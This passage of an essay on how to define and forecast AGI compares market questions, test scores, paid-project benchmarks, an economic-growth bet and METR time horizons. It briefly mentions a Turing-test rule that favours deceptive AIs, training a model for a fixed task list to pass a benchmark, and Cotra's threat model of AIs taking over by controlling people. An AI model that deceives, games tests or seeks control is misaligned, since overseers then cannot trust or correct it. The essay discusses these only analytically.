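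The forecasters' own explanations are less helpful. In late October 2025, when the median was October 17, 2027, the page of the question's author, Anthony, listed five "key factors" that users had voted on, none of which mentioned any of the tasks. The top factor, with 27 votes, was a Chinese war with Taiwan, which was marked as making AGI arrive "Earlier". Another, with 22 votes, was "AI become student of arts university in Vienna", which is presumably a joke.

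One trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet on "no" because of the "Montezuma's revenge" and "unified system" requirements. It is unclear how many forecasters read the conditions as closely. Some may have been predicting AGI as they imagine it, in which case the median mixes forecasts of two different events.

The latest forecast dates have moved back towards the present, by more than nine months for the weak question and more than two years for the strong one, probably because of the year's new models.

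### Training for the list

Developers can also train a system specifically for a fixed list of tasks. Someone could take an existing language model, train it further on Winograd schemas, SAT-style mathematics and Montezuma's Revenge, and claim to have built a weakly general AI. A single network would do all the tasks, so a judge would find no cobbled-together sub-systems, and the network could explain its answers. But it might be no better than before at any other task.

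The limits of ten SAT exams and 100 hours of play rule out the most direct drilling, and extra training on one task often makes a model worse at others, which could hurt it in the Turing test. But the developer may train the model on as many Winograd schemas and as much other mathematics as it likes. The objection that a model could pass without being general therefore seems right, although nobody appears to have built one for that purpose.

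The limits on practice may be the best part of the question. Many people think general intelligence is more about working out how to do something new than knowing how to do many things, and limiting practice at least tests for that. A stricter question could have a panel choose the tasks after the developer had finished the system. Forecasters would know how the panel would choose but not which tasks it would pick, and they would have to trust it to choose fairly.

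### A score from human psychometrics

The definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues has a much longer list of tasks. It covers ten domains of human ability, each divided into smaller parts with their own points. In on-the-spot reasoning, for instance, finding a hidden rule is worth four points and planning is worth one. To test for invented facts, an examiner may ask about Napoleon's South African campaign, which never took place. Hendrycks also led the work on MMLU and APPS, and his co-authors on the definition include Marcus, the sceptic in the Brundage bet.

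| Domain, each out of 10 | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

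A system can't raise its total much by excelling in one domain, because each domain is worth at most ten points. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper that compares definitions of AGI, rates the score highly for this breadth. It explains that psychologists fixed the domains before the argument about AI began, so a developer can't drop the ones its system fails. But the paper notes that the score measures coverage of many domains and doesn't require an AI to transfer its abilities to unfamiliar conditions. The definition also doesn't specify whether an AI may wait for a person to prompt it at each step.

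Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the ten scores equally is a choice and that the total can mislead. An AI that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores. But a bet usually needs one number, and Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released* sets the threshold at a score above 95%. Avoiding invented facts is worth only four points, and GPT-5 got none of them. A system that was as unreliable about facts as GPT-5 but perfect in everything else would score 96% and count as AGI.

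The treatment of outside help is also open to question. Hendrycks and colleagues describe web search and very long prompts as "capability contortions" that hide a weak memory. But they tested GPT-5 in a mode that can write out its reasoning before it answers, which could equally be described as using strong writing to hide weak logic. Many people would accept that an AI had a memory if it used a separate database to remember everything its user told it.

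Psychologists also use "general intelligence" to mean something more specific than a total test score. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor g. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that researchers have argued about general intelligence in AI mostly without referring to this work.

Language models used to show a similar pattern, but it has weakened. On four benchmarks, a single underlying dimension accounted for 92% of the differences between the models of 2023 and 2024, according to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026). That share fell to 64% after the arrival of models that reason before answering. The second dimension grew from a fifteenth of the size of the first to more than half, which implies that its share rose from about 6% to about 36%. A high score in one area is therefore a weaker predictor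 of scores in the others than it was, which strengthens the case for testing each area.

The same paper warns that tests made for people may not measure the same thing in machines. When researchers ranked language models by their answers to human psychological questionnaires, the ranking did not match one based on the models' behaviour in related tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions. This is only indirect evidence against the AGI score, because it concerns attitudes rather than abilities. It also matters more to someone predicting what an AI will do than to two people who have agreed to bet on a number.

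For a bettor, the more immediate problem is that no one updates the score. In August 2026, the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The score also departs somewhat from the ordinary standard. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the test, which takes more than a college degree. The sample questions include the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Most adults would lose points on these, so requiring 100% excludes most humans, though by a much smaller margin than requiring a Nobel Prize does. The score is not meant to predict how much work AI will automate, which is the reason many forecasters care about AGI.

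## The view that effects on work and the economy are the right test

Forecasters who care mainly about automation can track it more directly by watching what happens to work than by looking at test scores. If an AI can do what people do for less money, employers will want to use it, and the effects should show up in hiring and eventually in national output. Forecasters then don't have to decide how much an ability such as memory should count, because employers decide that when they choose whom to pay. A developer could still train an AI for this test, but only by making something employers want to buy, which is roughly what the test is meant to measure.

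OpenAI's charter takes this approach by defining artificial general intelligence in terms of "economically valuable work", as does Nilsson's employment test. More recent tests of this kind range from a judgement about a single employee to a statistic for the whole economy.

### The drop-in remote worker

A drop-in remote worker is an AI that an employer could hire in place of a person for any job done on a computer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the phrase, although a commenter on Manifold's *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?* credits the idea to the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. Because the standard covers only remote work, an AI can meet it without controlling a robot. Comparing the AI with an employee also takes in abilities that exams tend to miss, such as joining a project halfway through and remembering a colleague's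 explanation a month later.

Daniel Reeves tried to turn this into a betting question in Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* AI had already done several things he once thought would require AGI, such as explaining jokes and solving very hard mathematics problems, and he wanted a market that would not resolve on a technicality. He also wanted to allow for AGI arriving without drastically changing the world.

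Under Reeves's published rules, an AI that is both slower and more expensive than a person at market rates doesn't count. One that is slower but cheaper, or faster but more expensive, could count if it would commonly make business sense to use it instead of hiring someone. The AI need not be available to the public, but Reeves said he would err on the side of disbelieving a company that claimed to have one.

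Legal, ethical and public-relations reasons to prefer a human don't count either. If a bank would rather use an AI but the law requires a human, the AI still passes. This prevents regulation from delaying the answer, but a judge can't just count the employers who have switched. The judge has to work out what employers would do without those constraints, which official statistics don't measure.

The definition kept changing after trading began. One version on Manifold required the AI to pass a Turing test of at least two hours with expert judges, though passing was not sufficient. One participant objected that an honest AI would admit to being an AI, so the condition favoured deceptive ones. Reeves suggested that the human contestants could also pretend to be AIs, so that everyone would give the same answer. After another participant objected that a very capable AI could still fail the test,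 he made it neither necessary nor sufficient.

In April 2025 Reeves proposed a test for AGI: AI should be a better buy than a human worker at almost every price. An employer could do better only by paying a fortune for a rare superstar or saving money by hiring someone barely literate. A week later he favoured the levels in the DeepMind paper and said that all that remained was to choose one. "Competent" AGI beats the 50th percentile of skilled people and "expert" AGI the 90th, as Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* The choice of level alone could change the date when AGI is judged to have arrived by years.

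Reeves had warned people in capital letters not to trade until he had finished the definition, but both he and others traded anyway. Anyone who had bet on a late year because honest AIs fail Turing tests lost that reason for the bet when Reeves dropped the Turing test requirement.

One participant posted a checklist written by an AI, which included a 90% success rate on assigned tasks and competence in at least three fields of office work. Reeves hoped to avoid so much detail by asking whether employers generally prefer AI to people for remote jobs. But he noticed that this might become true first for the lowest-paid and least skilled workers, so the definition would also need to specify a share of the remote workforce.

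Without such details, people can declare the standard met whenever a product impresses them. In *I Think AGI Just Happened*, Miessler (2026) defines AGI as a system that can replace an average knowledge worker. Miessler thinks Anthropic's Claude Tag met that definition in July 2026, but an employer who had tried to replace such a worker with it might have disagreed.

### Testing AI on paid projects

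A researcher can also give AI real jobs and see whether the results are good enough to sell. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) did this in *Remote Labor Index* with 240 freelance projects, most of which they bought from people who had already done the work for clients. Each project has a written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. In one, a client wants a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Others involve architecture, animation, audio or data analysis.

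The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the whole set represents more than 6,000 hours of work worth about $144,000. Human evaluators compare the AI's version with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. Three evaluators vote on each project, and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators.

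The best agent's rate was 2.5% in October 2025 and has risen quickly since then. The table combines the first results with later ones from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Scale Labs. The project counts are calculated from the percentages.

| Results from | AI | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
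| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |

Better models explain only part of the increase. The early agents could spend up to $30 on each project. By mid-2026 the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The agents also had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticised their drafts. This support seems fair, since an employer would also give an AI good tools. But a bet on the index should say how much the AI may spend, because at $150 a project it could cost nearly as much as the median freelancer.

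A bet should also require human judges. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, the AI passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human judges passed 6.3%. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator along with a malformed 3D model, and a judge had to open the 3D model to notice the flaws. Even with human judges, a bet's outcome can depend on when the score is checked. The Decoder reported 16.1% for Fable 5, and the figure later became 15.8%, which would have changed the result of a bet on reaching 16%.

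An AI could score very well on the index and still be a poor employee. Its projects exclude work that involves talking to clients or whose results take months to judge. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI to become more useful in practice as its scores on the index rise, but consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to show that AI could do a whole job.

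A low score can also mislead. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that AI was already close to human level in areas such as writing and web search on GDPval, OpenAI's set of shorter professional tasks. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes part of the difference in scores to GDPval's detailed instructions, since real clients tend to leave out details.

The index gives some support to the idea that AI ability is jagged, far above people at some tasks and below them at others. In most forecasts based on task length, jobs that take a person longer are harder for an AI, but on these projects success did not fall as the human time rose. AI could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but it failed at transcribing music, so an employer who needed both would still need a musician.

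### A bet on economic growth

The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet in August 2026 that the American economy would soon grow faster than it ever has in peacetime. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho took the other side. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, and neither intelligence nor AGI appears in the winning condition.

Let Y(Q) be real US GDP per person in quarter Q, meaning output per person after removing inflation. Let M(Q − 4) be the highest value that it had reached in any quarter up to a year before Q. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033,

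Y(Q) ≥ 1.15 × M(Q − 4).

The 15% increase therefore has to happen within about a year. Without that limit, ordinary growth of 2% a year would produce the same increase in about seven years without AI.

Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a recovery from a recession doesn't count. Suppose output per person falls from 100 to 80 and then recovers to 96. It has grown by 20%, but it is still 4% below the old peak, so MacAskill's side wins nothing. Another clause limits "per person" to humans. Without it, if the government started counting AI systems as part of the population, output per person could fall during the boom that the bet is about.

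Anyone with the official figures could settle this bet by dividing one number by another. The bettors named the data series, published by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which has no stake in the outcome. If growth comes out between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will wait for the bureau's third estimate for that quarter. Later revisions don't reopen the bet once they have settled it. They need an arbiter only if something goes wrong, such as the bureau abandoning the series. The panel in the Brundage bet, by comparison, has to decide what a Pulitzer-calibre book is.

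MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even at a probability of 20%. The bettors adjust the stakes for inflation, but not for how much richer everyone would be after such growth. If an extra dollar is worth only half as much to the winners in that world, then a probability p makes the bet fair when

p × 4 × 0.5 = 1 − p,

which gives p = 1/3. Someone who thinks like this would need to be considerably more confident than the odds suggest. MacAskill may be less affected, because his winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other risks of catastrophe.

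Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes an older bet of this kind, between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders. Barnett wins if either world output or world energy consumption exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30% before 2043. The energy condition seems useful in case AI transforms industry in ways that output statistics don't capture.

### Why the signal might come late

Moll expects to win the bet despite his optimism about AI. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) describe themselves as "extremely bullish on AI" and say that an explosion in capabilities is already happening. They still consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable guess. If they are right, MacAskill would lose even if AGI arrived well before 2033.

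Productivity can lag behind AI's abilities partly because firms take time to change. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, said in a September 2026 discussion that the range of tasks AI could do by itself was doubling every four to seven months, but US productivity had not jumped. He explained, according to a Chinese-language report by Zhao (2026), that large companies have to reorganise their data and supply the AI with context before they gain much. The reorganisation is expensive, so productivity may even dip first.

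Regulation could cause further delay, since a hospital can't replace its doctors with software if the law requires a doctor. Customers may also prefer people. Parents might pay extra for a human teacher long after an AI could teach just as well, and the fact that the teacher still had a job would then be very weak evidence about what AI can do.

Output can also lag because some work remains for people. Suppose making a product takes 40 hours of desk work and 60 hours of manual work, and AI takes over all the desk work at almost no cost. If all the office workers can move to manual work, the same number of people can make 67% more, because each product now takes 60 hours of labor instead of 100. If the change takes ten years, output grows about 5% a year. For output to grow 15% a year, firms would have to complete the change in less than four years, including retraining the office workers.

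People who expect fast growth reply that AI could soon do the manual work too, and could speed up research, so the 60 hours would not stay fixed. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) treats growth above 30% a year as a serious possibility for this century. But people disagree about whether explosive growth would follow even if AI automated the vast majority of human tasks. In Asterisk's debate *The Great Inflection?*, one side gave it a 65% chance in that case, and the other gave it 10% to 20%.

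Someone can therefore expect AGI and still bet against the growth. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2033 and, if it does, a 20% chance of producing the required growth in time. If they also think nothing else could produce that growth, they should put its probability at 12% and side with Moll.

Forecasters can avoid much of the adoption delay by asking what AI could do instead of what employers have done with it. In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue from 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil estimated when 99% of fully remote jobs would be "automatable". Their medians were 4, 13 and 40 years. Such estimates don't depend on adoption, but they lack the evidence that made economic tests attractive, because nobody can observe that a job is automatable until someone has tried to automate it.

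A better reply applies to the drop-in worker in particular. A new employee doesn't need the company to reorganise its data first, because she can ask where things are and mostly knows after a few weeks. If firms must rebuild their systems before an AI is useful, the AI is not yet a drop-in worker, and slow adoption is partly evidence about its abilities. This reply seems to answer McCrory's explanation, but it doesn't address slow adoption caused by laws or by parents who want a human teacher.

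### Growth without general ability

The growth bet could also give a false positive, because a collection of specialised programs could raise output without any of them being general. One might design drugs, another run warehouses and a third write software. Reeves's standard would exclude them, since none could take over an ordinary remote job, but the growth bet would count the growth they produced.

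The size of the threshold makes it less likely that a narrow technology would pass the test. If AI transformed an industry that made up 10% of the economy and left the rest unchanged, that industry would have to grow by 150% in a year to raise total output by 15%. Growth that large would probably require a technology broad enough to change many industries at once. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers and found that AI had recently improved steadily across many kinds of task, with few sudden jumps in narrow areas. But they looked only at text-based tasks that language models could plausibly do, so their result can't rule out a boom driven by specialised machines.

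Some supporters of economic tests would accept that a growth bet doesn't settle the question of intelligence. A finance ministry planning its taxes needs to know about output, and it matters little whether one system or fifty produced it. The test is much less useful to people worried about losing control of AI, because a company could keep a very capable system for its own research and the output statistics might show nothing unusual for years. The Manifold market on drop-in workers by the end of 2027 counts an AI that its developer uses only internally, but outsiders would still have to find out that it exists.

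## The view that AGI should be dropped as a forecasting target

MacAskill and Moll could write their growth bet without the term AGI, and some researchers think forecasters should generally do the same. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in a 2026 essay that "AGI" is no longer useful and that people should name the specific development they mean.

### Definitions that came apart

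People have always defined AGI in different ways. Because AI has turned out to be jagged, much better at some tasks than others, it may meet one definition years before another. Toner says it once seemed possible that the differences between definitions wouldn't matter much in practice. If AI had progressed like a child going from preschool to a doctorate, it would have met all the definitions at roughly the same time, and a forecast for one would have served for the rest.

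Toner compares AGI to a cloud, which looks like a single object from far away. When researchers adopted the term in the early 2000s, existing programs could recognise zip codes or filter spam, and "general" described what they lacked well enough. Toner thinks AI has since entered the cloud. In April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, serious people announced that AGI had arrived, while others still put it a decade or more away.

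Specialists who know the same systems also disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks it arrived with language models, because mastering language let them attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, says a truly intelligent system would learn better from far less reading. Goertzel finds that GPT-6 Astra does only what he could do himself, though faster, and lacks a creative spark. More testing probably wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because they have different criteria for AGI.

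Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) treats the disagreement as evidence that AGI has not arrived, because the argument should have stopped if AI had crossed the threshold. But if Toner is right that there is no single threshold, people could go on arguing long after AI had met most of the definitions.

Andrew Conner makes a similar point in correspondence published by Milan. Machines dig holes far better than people and wash dishes about as well, but they still struggle to make clothes. Conner therefore thinks it is meaningless to ask when machines overtook people at "mechanical tasks". A commenter replied that there are plenty of possible tests for AGI, such as replacing a paralegal with an AI that needs no more supervision than a person would. But Toner worries that an AI could pass one such test years before or after it passed another.

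### The values in a definition

A separate objection is that no experiment can show which definition of AGI is correct, because choosing one involves political and ethical judgments. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) starts from the idea that intelligence is a "thick" concept, meaning one that both describes and evaluates. Health is also a thick concept, because calling someone healthy requires both facts about their body and a view about which conditions are good to be in.

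Definitions of AGI contain many such judgments. OpenAI's "economically valuable work" leaves out unpaid work, such as looking after one's own parents. The DeepMind levels exclude physical tasks, while the coffee test consists of one. Some researchers compare an AI with an individual, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom also considers the combined intellect of all humanity. Most definitions count only how well a system achieves its goals, although intelligence could also include the ability to tell which goals are worth pursuing.

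The DeepMind team wanted a neutral common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that the best standard for measuring progress may not be the best for assessing risks, and that somebody has to decide which risks matter most. They also note that the team rejected a rival definition, based on whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million, because it might encourage AI that pursues the wrong aims. That may be a good reason, but it concerns safety rather than what intelligence is.

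This is a much smaller problem for a bet than for public policy. Two people can bet on the coffee test without agreeing that making coffee is important, as long as they agree on what counts as making it. A government that plans around the same test has to defend the choice to everyone affected. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the value judgments in definitions of machine intelligence made openly and with more people taking part, but they don't conclude that people should stop defining it.

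### How much the wording matters

The best evidence that wording changes forecasts comes from the survey that produced the medians of 2047 and 2116. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some of them when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. The questions either gave probabilities and asked for years or gave years and asked for probabilities.

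| What machines can do | Form of the question | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | Both forms combined | 2047 |
| Every task | Researchers supply years | About 2040 |
| Every task | Researchers supply probabilities | About 2057 |
| Every occupation | Both forms combined | 2116 |

The 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is strange because occupations are made up of tasks. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. Both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", so delays in economic deployment should not explain the gap, although Sarma and colleagues describe the occupations question as requiring deployment. Their review also describes the tasks question as covering every task in one place and most professions in another, which lends some support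 to Toner's complaint.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, which also exceeded sixty years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys. One possible cause is that people asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. This may have made the obstacles to automation more vivid.

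The form of a question can matter even more when probabilities are small. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes a 2023 survey in which the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in "1 in X" odds and saw examples of other unlikely events, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

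A newer survey avoids some of these problems by defining AGI in detail. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers collected in April and May 2026 from AI experts and from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available and outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It may cost at most five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median forecast date, assuming this happens, was 2050.

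That date is easy to misread, because it applies only if the panel does agree. The overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. For an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance has to be

0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625,

which is halfway between the 50% that experts gave for 2050 and the 75% that they gave for 2065. The even-odds date is therefore around 2057, if the medians can stand for one person's forecast. A footnote to the same results gives a different definition of AGI, which requires an AI to beat "top human performance" and has no cost limit. The experts presumably answered the detailed version, but anyone who quotes the date could easily attach it to the other one.

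Sarma and colleagues call AGI "a family of related concepts" and distinguish between the existence of a capable system, its widespread use and its measurable effects on society. In exercises in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI. Sarma and colleagues keep the term, but suggest that governments reconsider their plans when observable events occur, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own.

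### AI that could survive without people

Toner similarly argues that a forecaster who expects a sudden change should name its cause instead of forecasting AGI. The cause might be AI that fully automates AI research, adapts as well as humans do, no longer needs people, or becomes conscious. These are more specific than AGI, but a judge would have much the same trouble deciding whether an AI adapts as well as humans do, and more trouble deciding whether it is conscious.

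Ajeya Cotra described one of these milestones, a "completely self-sufficient AI population", in January 2026. It is a set of AI systems, with the chips, robots, factories and power stations they depend on, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz for silicon, make chips and find new materials when the old ones ran out. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and probably will within ten.

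Cotra had been arguing with people who thought AGI was already here. The policy writer Dean Ball had said that Claude Opus 4.5 basically met OpenAI's definition, and she disagreed, partly because the model couldn't run a profitable vending machine. She was more interested in a disagreement about the future. She expects many people who say we already have AGI to find her ten-year forecast absurd, and this disagreement is easier to see with the new milestone than with the term "AGI".

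Cotra also chose the milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. AIs that killed everyone before they could maintain their own power supply would soon shut down, so self-sufficiency has to come before that kind of takeover. AIs could also take over without being self-sufficient, by controlling people and making them do the physical work.

The milestone would not be met if an AI could run the whole supply chain but companies still employed people to build power stations. Cotra considers this dependence on deployment an advantage. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own production within a couple of years of being able to, and says that anyone who doubts this has a real disagreement with her about the future.

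The milestone is flawed as a resolution criterion, though, because nobody can remove all the humans to test it. Cotra admits in a footnote that there will probably be an ambiguous period when AIs do most of the research and robots are everywhere, but it is unclear how replaceable the few remaining workers are. Bettors could use a smaller test, such as a chip factory and its power plant running for a year with no people inside, but somebody would still have to judge whether the AIs could replace everything brought in from outside. Cotra's ten predictions for 2026 are much easier to check.

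### Measures without a threshold

Forecasters can also avoid the threshold by predicting a quantity. The best-known one is the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI, and fits a curve for the AI's chance of success. If a task takes a person time t, the curve has the form

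P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where k measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is 50%, and h is the time horizon.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the longest time horizon of any public model in November 2026 at 27 hours, measured on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest in March 2025 was about an hour. The paper estimates that horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

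Two people who disagree about AGI can bet on whether the horizon will pass 100 hours by a given date and get feedback quickly. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert predicted 3.4. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The median expert gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030. At one doubling every four months, AI would get from 1.5 hours to eight in about ten months, so the experts' forecast implied that progress would slow down a lot.

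The time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra could work independently for 12 hours at 50% reliability but only 70 minutes at 80%. If both points lie on a curve of this form, k is about 0.6 and, by extrapolation, the model would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 20 seconds. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would require many more tasks, all very short.

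The horizon also depends on which tasks METR includes. METR (2026) acknowledged that a new set of tasks had slightly changed the quantity it was estimating, so a bet should name the version. Some doublings of the horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

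The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if those times were systematically wrong by as much as people usually differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The true value of a 27-hour horizon would then be 12 hours or 62, a difference easily large enough to change the outcome of a bet on the level.

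A long horizon on checkable tasks may also be a fairly weak guide to performance on other work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's data with figures for real work inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The curve alone therefore can't show when AI will be able to do most jobs. A forecaster would also have to choose a horizon and a kind of work, which brings back much of the argument about definitions.

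### The word is still in use

The main reply to Toner is that people will go on using the term "AGI" in contracts, laws and public arguments, so somebody will have to define it. If a legislature puts it in a statute, a court can't refuse to apply it because the concept is vague. Laws often set precise thresholds for vague concepts. For example, many countries treat people as adults from their eighteenth birthday, even though maturity develops gradually, because a somewhat arbitrary cutoff is better than arguing about each person.

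The best-known contract supports this reply less than it used to. Huxiu reports that OpenAI and Microsoft have replaced the AGI trigger in their agreement with a fixed term. The two companies, with a great deal of money at stake, thus did roughly what Toner recommends and chose a condition that is easy to check. When a reporter asked Brockman in September 2026 whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the word was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a mission-level, even spiritual, concept.

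The case for dropping AGI is stronger in public debate, where nobody can amend the terms. Toner doesn't expect people to stop using the word immediately. She suggests "superintelligence" for AI far beyond today's, because such AI is still distant enough to discuss without a precise definition, but one of her readers already sees misleading definitions of that word appearing. People have also made predictions about AGI, and anyone who wants to check Musk's prediction of 2029 will have to decide what he meant.

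## Whether success at one hard task shows general ability

Forecasters who go on using the word AGI can treat a feat as evidence for it, but they have to decide how far one success should change their minds. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the answer once they supply three numbers. Write A for "AGI exists" and F for "an AI has achieved the feat". Then

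P(A | F) = P(F | A) × P(A) / [P(F | A) × P(A) + P(F | not A) × P(not A)].

Suppose a forecaster gave AGI a 20% probability before the feat, and thinks an AGI would have achieved it with probability 60%, since its owners might have had other uses for it. The third number is the chance that a system without general ability would have managed the feat anyway. If that chance is 2%, the probability of AGI rises to

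0.6 × 0.2 / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.136 = 88%.

If the chance is 30%, the probability of AGI rises only to 0.12/0.36, or 33%.

| Chance that a non-general system achieves the feat | Probability of AGI after the feat |
|---|---|
| 2% | 88% |
| 5% | 75% |
| 15% | 50% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 60% | 20% |

In the last row the feat is as likely without AGI as with it, so it is not evidence of AGI. An AGI's chance of success matters much less than a non-general system's, since raising it from 60% to 90% would lift the 33% only to 43%. People start from different probabilities of AGI, but the feat multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, which is 30 if a non-general system had a 2% chance of success and 2 if it had a 30% chance. When one person concludes from a feat that AGI has arrived and another doesn't, they probably disagree about what a non-general system could have done.

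### Chess and protein folding

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. This was a reasonable guess at the time, because only people had ever played excellent chess, and they could all do many other things. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. Someone who had given a non-general system a 2% chance of winning would have been badly wrong.

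A program can score well even on tests that psychologists designed to measure general intelligence without having general ability. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe described a program of about 960 lines, written as an undergraduate project, that scored above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests. It recognised a few common types of question, such as filling in the missing number in a series, and guessed at the rest.

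Protein folding is a better comparison for a prize-level feat. Biologists had spent about fifty years trying to predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted most of the protein shapes in a blind contest about as accurately as laboratory experiments could determine them. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. AlphaFold could not have chosen the problem, explained why it mattered or moved on to a different one. People did all of that, designed the network and trained it on roughly 170,000 structures that other scientists had worked out over decades. Most of the general ability in the project therefore seems to have come from people.

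These cases should raise the estimated probability that a non-general system could accomplish a feat, but the size of the increase depends on the feat. Chess has exact rules and a clear winner, and protein folding had a large stock of known answers to learn from. Investigative journalism has none of these features, and nobody has built a specialised program that does it. A supporter of using prize-level feats as tests could fairly argue that chess and protein folding are too different from such feats to serve as precedents.

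### The feats and failures of 2026

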